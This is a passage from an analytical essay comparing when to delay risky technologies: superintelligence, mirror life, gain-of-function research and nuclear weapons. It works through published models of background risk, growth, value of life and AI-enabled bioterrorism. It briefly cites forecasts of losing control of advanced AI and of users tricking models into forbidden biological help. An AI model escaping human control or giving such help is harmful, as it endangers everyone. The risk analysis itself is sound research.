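Other estimates of background risk raise the threshold somewhat. McAleese added up Ord's figures for all the major step risks apart from AI, including technologies nobody has thought of yet, and got about 8% for the century. The 2022 tournament's forecasts for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are another check, but they cover global catastrophes rather than existential ones. The table keeps *r* at 10% and spreads each risk evenly over the years.

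| Source of the background estimate | Background risk per year | Yearly fall in AI risk that would justify delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, pandemics and nuclear war | 0.03% | 0.03 points |
| Superforecasters, pathogens and nuclear weapons | 0.06% | 0.06 points |
| McAleese, all other step risks | 0.09% | 0.08 points |
| Tournament experts, pathogens and nuclear weapons | 0.15% | 0.13 points |

A one-point improvement would be insufficient only if background risk exceeded 1.1% a year, which means a 67% chance of catastrophe within a century. Few people who worry about AI think the risk from everything else is that high.

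The rule also gives a rough estimate of the risk of never launching. If launching superintelligence today carried a 10% risk, a world that permanently gave it up would take about three centuries to accumulate the same risk at Ord's rates.

### What would reverse the result

The rule favours delay only while *r* is falling, and it might not fall for long. McAleese assumed steady progress, reasoning that a growing number of researchers would make up for diminishing returns. But cutting the risk from 2% to 1% could be far harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. If *r* instead starts at 10% and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, then with Ord's background rate the best time to launch is a little over thirty years away, when *r* has fallen to about a third of a percent. Waiting that long raises the chance of survival from 90% to about 98.5%, and waiting longer lowers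 that chance. If research removes less than about 0.3% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is now.

Delay could also make *r* rise. McAleese's main worry here is a hardware overhang, in which powerful chips become cheap and plentiful before anyone has built a superintelligence with them. More groups could then afford to build one, including groups too poor to employ a safety team. A war during the delay might also wreck the cooperation that a safe launch needs. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their effort between speed and safety. In the model, more resources per company always bring AGI forward, but they can raise or lower the chance of disaster once it arrives, depending on the size of the market. A policy that cut companies' resources would therefore delay AGI but might make it more dangerous.

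Yearly averages can also mislead, because other technologies bring step risks too. Suppose one will arrive in 2040 with a 3% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which a safe superintelligence would prevent. Postponing AI from 2039 to 2041 adds about 2.7 points of risk, more than the two points that two years of progress at McAleese's rate would remove. Postponing it from 2035 to 2037 adds no risk from this source. If AI came first, it could help with later technologies, but McAleese objects that hurrying AI also leaves less time for alignment research. Slowing the other technology would avoid the problem without hurrying AI.

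The best time to launch also depends on whose survival counts. A government that fears destruction by an enemy might put its own background risk at 1% a year. If research removes a tenth of AI's risk each year, that government does best by launching when *r* falls to about 9%, while humanity does best by waiting until it falls to a third of a percent. A new safety technique could backfire if it brought the risk low enough that a frightened government would launch but left it far too high for everyone else.

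### State risk within AI

The rule treats AI as harmless until launch. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* drops that assumption and divides AI's own danger into two parts. Operating a model of a given capability creates danger every month, and training a stronger one creates danger with each gain in capability. If *F* is the level of capability, the total hazard without any safety research is

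∫ (operating hazard at *F* ÷ speed at *F*) d*F* + ∫ (training hazard at *F*) d*F*

The pace of development affects only the risk from operating models. Halving the pace doubles the months spent operating each model and leaves the risk from training unchanged.

How much danger those extra months add depends on when the slowing happens. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that put the chance of losing control of AI at 75% during an 18-month sprint from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The group judged that a strict safety regime could cut this to about 40%. The paper models the regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the sprint. To reach the 40% figure, each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

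The 35-point drop in risk, from 75% to 40%, is an assumption of the model, so it shouldn't count as evidence that pauses work. The model is more informative about how much a pause could increase risk. If safety researchers achieved nothing during the pause, the risk would rise only from 75% to about 76%, since the systems that exist at the start aren't very dangerous. If their work were half as productive as the 40% figure requires, and the full-speed risk were still 75%, the pause would leave a risk of about 57%, so even quite disappointing research would justify a pause at that stage.

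A late pause would be dangerous in the same scenario, because operating the most capable system at the end of the sprint carries a hazard of about 0.6 a month. Running it at that level for one month would mean a chance of disaster above 40%. Bostrom's advice to move quickly and then pause before full deployment assumes that researchers learn much more from a nearly finished system. They might, but they would need to keep it under control while they studied it.

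### Pathogens and mirror life

Under the timing rule, waiting has a downside only because a safe launch is assumed to end other risks. The calculation is very different for biology, since nobody expects a mirror bacterium to prevent other risks such as nuclear war.

The rule is easy to generalise. Let *c* be the share of background hazard that the technology would remove if its arrival went well. Over any fixed stretch of time, delay lowers total risk if

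yearly fall in *r* > *c* × *h* × (1 − *r*)

*c* is 1 for a superintelligence that ends every other danger and 0 for mirror life, so any improvement in safety is enough to justify delaying mirror life. *c* could even be negative, because a self-replicating organism or a stored enhanced virus, once it exists, might escape from a laboratory in any later year. The technology then creates a state risk of its own, and delay helps even if nobody makes the step safer, because the world spends fewer years exposed to that risk.

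If *c* is 0 and safety never improves, delaying mirror life postpones the risk without reducing it. Only a permanent stop removes the risk, which fits the aim of the researchers who want to ensure that nobody ever creates mirror life. A permanent stop on superintelligence is a harder choice, because the background risk would continue indefinitely.

Gain-of-function research falls in between, since stopping it might prolong the danger from natural pandemics. But McAleese, citing Ord, puts the existential risk from natural pandemics at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Even if the research could end them, a year's delay would add only 0.0001 percentage points of existential risk, about 1/300 of the threshold for AI. The superforecasters put the chance of a natural pandemic killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 1%. On the same assumption, a year's delay would add about 0.013 percentage points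 of risk of global catastrophe. People who care mainly about extinction can therefore dismiss this risk from delay more easily than people who care about all very deadly pandemics.

### When faster progress is safer

The timing rule considers one technology at a time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider the pace of technology as a whole. They object to earlier economic work that treated technological stagnation as perfectly safe. If the world already has dangerous technologies, progress can lower risk by bringing solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for safety. In the version dated December 2025, they conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high".

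An earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), starts with a hazard rate δ that depends only on the overall level of technology, *A*. Cumulative risk *X* is the hazard added up over all future time, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−*X*). Since technology passes through each level once, they can add up the hazard over levels instead of years:

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) ÷ (speed at *A*) d*A*

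If technology advances twice as fast, the world spends half as long at each level of technology, which halves the risk there. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the world must spend 50 years at a hazard of 0.1% a year and then 50 years at 0.3%, after which it is safe. The cumulative hazard is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2, and the chance of survival is 82%. At twice the speed, the cumulative hazard is 0.1 and the chance of survival is 90%. The faster path is safer in the long run, but people living through it would reach the more dangerous period 25 years earlier and might reasonably think that speed had made them less safe.

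Stopping altogether is the worst choice in this model. If technology freezes at a level where the hazard is 0.3% a year, the hazard stays there forever, and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. If the hazard doesn't approach zero on any path, catastrophe may be inevitable however fast technology advances.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard would fall because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, they gain less from additional consumption and would lose a more valuable future in a catastrophe, so they become willing to give up more consumption for protection. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the same idea as hurrying to become rich enough to "pivot hard to safety". Risk rises at first, as some kinds of pollution do in a growing economy, then falls once people can afford to reduce it. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets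 curve.

In the formal version, a planner chooses what fraction *x* of possible consumption to allow, and the hazard is

δ = constant × *A*^α × *x*^β

With *x* fixed, better technology always raises the hazard. The planner can offset this by lowering *x*. The model requires β to exceed α, so a society could spend all the gains from new technology on safety and become safer without becoming poorer. Whether risk falls fast enough for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure this with a parameter γ, which must exceed 1 for such survival to be possible. They use 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics.

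In their illustration, the hazard is now 0.1% a year, peaks in about 25 years and then declines, which gives humanity a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping all technology forward by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, or 0.07 points for each year. This gain is small beside McAleese's guess that delaying AI by a year removes a whole percentage point of risk. If that guess is right, the delay would be worthwhile even if every other technology had to wait as well.

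### When the danger is in the step

Much of this changes if risk comes from developing technologies rather than having them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and in conference slides they gave a frontier virology laboratory and an AI with unknown but immediate effects as examples. They model it by multiplying the hazard by speed^ζ, where ζ (zeta) sets how strongly the yearly risk depends on the pace of development.

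If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the danger per year and halves the number of years, so total risk stays the same. The economist Chad Jones's "Russian roulette" model works this way, since each pull of the trigger is equally dangerous however quickly it follows the last. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous and doubles the total risk. If ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the total risk. Stopping completely is safest if existing technology carries no danger.

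These results can change if a planner responds well to danger. Once the planner in the model starts sacrificing consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With the illustrative numbers, that limit is 5, so a brief acceleration can lower total risk even when the danger rises steeply with speed.

This result depends on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases is one such measure, because a single system can check for leaks from any number of laboratories, whereas each laboratory has to buy its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the savings from sharing, and say that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous.

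### Speeding up only some technologies

2PM's *Strategy* (2026) concludes from this work that pausing "merely increases exposure time" once the world contains danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model supports that only for what they call a perfectly balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up or slows down together, and they give a counterexample to the general claim.

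In it, the hazard at time *t* is *A* × *x*, where *A* is technology that people can accelerate and *x* is the effect of safety measures that improve on their own schedule. They set *x* = (1 + *t*)^(−2), so protection keeps getting better whatever happens to *A*. Technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*. The total hazard is then

*X* = ∫ (1 + *t*)^(*k* − 2) d*t*, from *t* = 0 onwards

With *k* = 0.5, the integral is 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14%. With *k* = 1.5, dangerous technology advances faster than protection, so the integral is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

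People who want to slow AI usually think that capabilities are advancing quickly while alignment research, legislation and international agreements move at a pace that more computing power can't easily change. The timing rule has the same structure, because *r* falls with calendar time. If researchers could learn nothing more about safety until they had a more capable system to study, slowing AI would slow safety research too, and waiting would achieve very little.

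We therefore can't use the general result to decide whether to slow a single technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more good than changing the speed of all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, which is largely about the benefits of faster science, also acknowledges that several years of differential technology development could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

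Almost no other technology depends on mirror life, so banning it would barely affect general growth. AI is less clear-cut. If it comes to do most of the world's research, slowing it would also slow work on vaccines and pathogen detection, as well as the growth that pays for safety. The policy would then be more like the broad slowdown that Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn about. A ban on one kind of training run would resemble that slowdown much less than a general cap on computing power would.

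### Will risk ever fall to a low level?

Both the timing rule and the growth model depend on a safe period at the end. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts there will be one. His paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) examines the idea, associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan, that humanity is in a uniquely dangerous era and will be fairly safe if it survives.

The value of reducing existential risk this century depends on how long the dangerous era lasts and how far risk falls afterward. Suppose the risk is 20% per century and an action cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%. If the dangerous era lasts two centuries and risk then drops to 0.01% per century, Thorstad calculates that the action is worth 160 centuries of human life at today's value. If risk drops only to 1% per century, the action is worth 1.6 centuries. If the era lasts fifty centuries, the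 action is worth a tenth of a century.

Thorstad's basic objection to predictions of a safer future is that people who believe risk is high now usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Hopes that humanity will grow wiser lack detail. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad thinks the Kuznets curve is probably the best argument for a safer future, but finds it weak.

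Thorstad criticized Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, in which the danger comes from consumption. He points out that the risks people fear most, such as rogue AI and bioterrorism, come from technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it. And societies may spend too little on safety, because protection against extinction benefits every country and each would prefer to let the others pay for it.

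*Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, a commentary on the economic argument, defends the focus on consumption by arguing that ideas in research papers do no direct damage, and that a civilisation could know how to build nuclear weapons and never build them. This argument is stronger for nuclear weapons than for pathogens, because many people might be able to follow a published recipe for a pathogen.

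Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that Thorstad was criticising an earlier draft and that they believe their current model is robust to the objection. They are right about the part of the objection that concerns what drives risk, because their new model makes better technology raise the hazard directly and still produces a Kuznets curve. But the curve appears partly because they require β to exceed α, which means that people can always buy enough safety to keep up with new dangers. Thorstad's asteroid example is a reason to doubt that assumption.

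The new model also still assumes that a planner spends the right amount. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy could weaken or overturn their conclusion, and they cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that actual policy is far from optimal. They maintain that slower progress would be safer overall only if the policy failure were severe and lasting.

Thorstad deliberately set aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous era. Setting *c* to 1 in the timing rule assumes that it does. Someone who extends Thorstad's doubts to AI should set *c* closer to 0, in which case waiting for safer AI adds almost no background risk. Scepticism about a safe future makes survival worth less in the very long run, but it also removes one of the main reasons to hurry.

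## What is lost by waiting, and for which technology is the loss greatest?

Even if two technologies are equally dangerous, the case for delaying one can be weaker because more is lost by waiting. Suppose each has a 1% chance of killing everyone, but one would cure cancer and the other would produce a slightly better glue. Delaying the cancer cure by a year would mean millions more deaths, while delaying the glue would do almost no harm.

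Bostrom tries to measure this loss for AI in his 2026 working paper on the timing of superintelligence. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured diseases and reversed ageing could prevent most of those deaths. The paper takes the person-affecting view, so it counts only what people alive today stand to gain or lose.

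### Years of life against the risk of extinction

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He also assumes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they live. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching now would kill everyone with probability *x*, a launch raises life expectancy when

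(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below 97%. The 97% threshold comes from comparing launching today with never launching, so it doesn't mean anyone should accept a risk that high when they could wait for a lower one.

The threshold also depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a technology would add *G* years to the average person's life, the highest risk worth taking is *G* ÷ (40 + *G*).

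| Average gain in life | Highest extinction risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1,360 years | 97% |
| 20 years | 33% |
| 1 year | 2.4% |
| 0.1 years (about five weeks) | 0.25% |

Bostrom himself gives the 20-year case, in which ageing somehow remains untreated. To justify a 10% risk, a technology would have to add about four and a half years to the average life, which would be hard for anything except a medical revolution.

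People who care less about the distant future should accept less risk. If each year of life counts 3% less than the year before, the threshold for the 1,400-year case falls from 97% to about 44%.

### The same rule for biology and nuclear weapons

Chemists can make the useful mirror molecules without creating a mirror organism, so a mirror bacterium would add roughly nothing to anyone's life expectancy. The highest risk worth taking to create one is therefore roughly zero. Someone who thinks mirror life has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction and AI a 10% chance can consistently want to ban mirror life and build AI.

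The loss from delaying gain-of-function research is harder to judge. Its defenders expect it to help scientists design vaccines and predict how viruses evolve. Critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch reply that a mutation can behave differently in another strain, so the experiments are less useful for prediction than they seem, and that researchers can answer many of the same questions with safer methods.

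Suppose the research prevented one pandemic as deadly as Covid-19, with 7 million deaths, and that each victim would have lived another 15 years. Averaged over everyone alive, the gain is about five days of life per person, which would justify an extinction risk of roughly 1 in 3,000. But an escaped virus is much more likely to cause an ordinary pandemic than to kill everyone, so the main question is whether the research prevents more pandemic deaths than it causes. The two sides disagree about both numbers.

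Governments claim that the main benefit of nuclear weapons is that they deter war. A freeze on new warheads would give up only the deterrence those warheads would add, which is probably small for a country that already has thousands. A country with no warheads and a nuclear-armed enemy might believe it loses much more by going without them.

Superintelligence therefore has by far the most to lose from delay, provided that it would deliver the medicine Bostrom hopes for.

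### How long to wait for superintelligence

A developer can also wait and launch later. Let *p* be the risk of a launch today and *k* the rate at which safety research reduces it. Let *m*₀ be today's death rate (1/40 a year) and *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). In Bostrom's basic model, the wait that gives people alive today the most years of life is

*t* = (1/*k*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *k*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

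If this is negative, the best time to launch is now. Bostrom gives results for a wide range of assumptions, including these:

| Share of the remaining AI risk removed each year | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
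| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon finished. They are often short when research is very slow too, because waiting achieves little.

These answers are very different from those of the timing rule in the previous section, which maximised humanity's chance of survival. With a 10% risk today and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait under that rule was about thirty years, but under Bostrom's formula it is best to launch immediately. The background danger in the survival rule was the chance that something else destroys humanity, about 0.03% a year. In Bostrom's model it is 2.5% a year, because every ordinary death counts.

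At a 10% risk, a year's delay must therefore remove about 2.2 percentage points of AI risk to be worthwhile if the aim is to maximise the years lived by people alive today, but only 0.03 if the aim is to keep humanity alive. McAleese's guess is that a year of research removes one point, which would easily justify delay under the second aim but is less than half of what the first requires. People with these different aims would still disagree about delay even if they agreed on how dangerous AI is.

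Giving later years less value generally lengthens the wait in this model. With a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, a 3% discount rate extends it from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, it is again best to launch immediately.

Bostrom also considers a version that separates the time before AGI exists from any pause between building it and deploying it. He assumes that safety research would go very fast for the first weeks or months after researchers had the real system to study, fairly fast for about another year, and slowly after that. Under this assumption, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. If researchers can also test the system, launching soon after good results and waiting after bad ones is better than setting a fixed date. Little direct evidence supports the assumed burst of progress.

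Bostrom also lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. If it comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Work could move to secret projects or to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift AI development to the military. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require an oppressive authority, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

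He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, since that requires no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that any lead is now only a few months. International bans can last longer, though they carry more of the dangers he lists.

### What economic growth is worth

Bostrom's results depend mainly on longer lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts by asking how much extinction risk extra wealth alone would justify. In his first model, using AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use, though he says he made up the 1%.

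The answer depends on γ, which, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner, measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing can't rise above a certain level, however rich people become. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start using the AI at either value of γ.

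Jones then considers a one-time extinction risk when AI is adopted, and adds the possibility that AI halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| What AI delivers if it goes well | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

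When γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is 2 or 3, doubling people's lifespans justifies far more risk than making them infinitely rich. Extra consumption soon matters little to the rich, but fewer deaths from heart disease can directly offset a higher risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. Medical cures are therefore a much better argument for AI than economic growth.

The loss from waiting also depends on how much the economy would grow without AI. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model to allow for a pause and for growth that doesn't come from AI, and finds that such growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

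In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a much more cautious result for AI that can do all human work and raises growth to 30% a year. With γ at 2 and a 3% discount rate, they would build it only if the chance of immediate extinction were below about 1 in 100,000, but with γ at 1 they would accept a chance of about 45%.

Two models with γ at 2 give very different limits, 4.9% and 0.001%, apparently because they place different values on a year of life today. Jones sets it at about six times a year's consumption, in line with the values U.S. regulators use. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing at zero when consumption is one unit, which they call bare subsistence, and their published results are consistent with a starting level of about 47,000 units. When γ is 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, and people are so close to the model's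 ceiling on wellbeing that they gain almost nothing from getting richer. Starting their model from Jones's value of life instead raises the limit to about 8%. The 0.001% limit is therefore weak evidence for extreme caution, though even 8% is below many estimates of AI risk.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even with γ at 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. In an economy growing at 30% a year, that would only mean reaching each level of wealth about seven years later.

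### How much to pay for safety

Society can also spend money to make AI safer without delaying it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive anyway and uses Covid-19 as a benchmark. The United States effectively gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

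U.S. agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. How much to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In the main case, Jones assumes that the extinction risk is 1% over ten years, that at most half of that risk can be removed, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

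He also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The right amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it. These figures exclude future people. Including one future generation, the same size as today's population, raises the main figure from 15.8% to 29.5%.

These sums are for spending that leaves AI's benefits intact, so a pause isn't necessarily worth the same amount. Suppose a one-year pause would cut the extinction risk from 1% to 0.5%. If AI would also have halved the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5% that year, the pause would lead to about as many deaths as it prevented. Funding safety research doesn't delay AI's benefits, which is a good reason to prefer it to a pause wherever it would reduce the risk as much.

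Governments may not be willing to spend nearly this much. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, calculated that U.S. spending on asteroid defence, which also protects everyone on Earth, implies a value of only about $0.75 million per American life, compared with $7.5 million in Jones's calculation. Chevalier suggests that countries may leave others to pay for protection, and expects the problem to be worse for AI because a country that holds back also gives up profits.

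### Future people

Bostrom's earlier work helped make humanity's future a central concern in debates about existential risk, so his choice to set it aside in this paper surprised many readers. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper leaves out everyone who might live later. A commenter on the online version of Bostrom's paper added that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality.

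Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct on its own, but that it is worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view. He also argued that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might exist thousands of years from now. That is true, but the paper's calculations assume indifference to whether future people exist at all, which is very different from spending less on them.

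Counting future people usually favours patience, because they would lose little from a short delay and everything from extinction, but this doesn't hold in every model. When Jones gives more weight to the future and assumes that AI delivers infinite wealth, the tolerable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same. If AI halves the death rate, it instead rises from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. This version compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If people could wait until AI was safer and still get the longer lives, taking a 91% risk would no longer be justified.

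Governments don't have to settle population ethics before they act. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They also warn that one prominent argument based on future generations would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which democratic governments can't demand.

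### Who gains, who risks death, and who decides

An average can hide large differences between people. If a successful launch adds only 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 8 years left should accept a risk of up to 71%, but someone with 60 years left should accept no more than 25%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

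That argument assumes that the worst off would get the treatment. If only a tenth of the population did, average life expectancy would still rise to 176 years and Bostrom's rule would allow a 77% risk, but the other nine-tenths would face that risk for no gain. Bostrom mentions that leading countries and developers might benefit more, but leaves the question outside the paper's scope. Jones's finding that poor people should be more willing to gamble on growth has the same weakness, because it assumes that they would benefit from that growth.

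Häggström also objects that Bostrom ignores what people want. He expects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their families. Grandparents may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may prefer an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. They may well, but no opposing preference offsets the wish that humanity should continue, and Bostrom concedes that this wish needs a separate analysis.

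The surgery analogy is weakest on consent. Unlike a patient who agrees to an operation, a developer who launches a superintelligence risks everyone's life, not only their own. Häggström thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. When a commenter raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that a patient may want to know the trade-offs before choosing, and that analysing them doesn't settle who should choose. The reply is fair, but it also means that even a correct calculation wouldn't give a company permission to launch.

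Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. Häggström calls the paper's stated focus on existing people a "deniability clause" and insists that Bostrom take responsibility for what he chooses to study now and what he postpones. A commenter expected people to quote the paper loosely in favour of speeding up AI, and Bostrom replied that this was plausible. Bostrom also words a central claim differently in two versions, calling it "clear" in one and only "plausible" in the other that people would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon.

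### Whether the cures need superintelligence

The loss from waiting includes only benefits that people can't get another way. If ordinary medicine and weaker AI could raise remaining life expectancy to 700 years, superintelligence would only double it, and the go/no-go threshold would fall from 97% to 50%.

Better medicine would also reduce the risk of dying while waiting. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, without AGI. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of death than they would face by waiting 10 years today. He doubts this will happen soon, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. But unless a superintelligence found a way around trials, they would slow its treatments too, and some of the deaths he attributes to delay would happen anyway.

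The loss from a slowdown depends on what it stops. A ban on superintelligence that left medical AI alone would preserve some of the benefits, while a general cap on computing power would preserve fewer. Nobody knows whether narrower AI systems could cure ageing, and the answer could change the loss from delay by more than any of the discount rates in Bostrom's tables.

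## How much does AI add to biological risk?

Some of the danger that experts attribute to AI would come through biology, so it could be counted as either an AI risk or a biological risk. AI could help people cause an epidemic in three ways. A chatbot might guide a novice through work that normally takes years of training. It might also speed up a trained scientist's planning, analysis and paperwork. Specialised design tools, trained on genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary text, might propose viruses or toxins not found in nature.

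AI advice to novices would mostly increase the number of people who could make a known pathogen. Biological design tools could make the pathogen more dangerous, but people would still need a laboratory to make it. These two risks may also combine. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry group, warns that a general AI agent combined with such tools may have abilities that testers miss when they examine the agent and the tools separately.

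### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. If those annual risks stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one.

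Most participants thought AI wouldn't pass that test until after 2030. The institute then ran it with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match the virologists in April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers now imply a risk of about 1.5% a year.

A second panel disagreed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the forecasts of 77 people whom the institute surveyed some months after o3's result. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. These were different people, so perhaps nobody changed their mind, but experts seem to have found the test more alarming before AI passed it than afterwards. That would be reasonable if they had learned that passing it takes less practical ability than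 they had supposed, and less reasonable if they had just got used to the result.

The 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, also asked about safeguards, in a different scenario. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% when the experts assumed two safeguards. AI companies would have to keep their most capable models proprietary and prevent users from tricking the models into giving forbidden help, and major economies would require firms selling synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts therefore thought these safeguards could cancel most of AI's effect, provided governments and companies adopted them.

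Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, builds an estimate from its parts. The model covers only "lone wolf" attacks, by individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus. In simplified form, the annual chance of an epidemic is

*P* ≈ *N* × *r* × *e*

where *N* is the number of people who could make a virus and avoid being stopped, *r* is the chance that each of them tries in a given year, and *e* is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, which Righetti puts at about 20%. In the AI scenario, 10 percentage points more of the people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering can make a virus as complex as influenza, and AI also helps them plan an attack. *N* then rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual risk from 0.15% to 1.0%. The risk grows less than the number of capable people does, because Righetti assumes that the newly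 capable are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates.

| Estimate | Annual risk without the AI capability | With it | With it and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI matches top virologists on a test | 0.3% | 1.5% | not given |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI lets half of non-experts make influenza | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.4% |
| Righetti: AI helps lone attackers | 0.15% | 1.0% | not given |
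| Eleven reviewers of Righetti's model | 0.1% | 0.6% | not given |

The similar numbers offer little reassurance, because Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the estimate of how likely a capable person is to try rests on very few past cases. In both the model and the survey, the added risk depends heavily on whether AI enables novices to do laboratory work, which researchers can test.

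### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test so far. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other half could use only the internet.

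The tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that causes no known disease. The organisers set the goals but supplied no methods, so participants had to work out what to do and which materials to request. They worked alone and could try each task as often as they liked.

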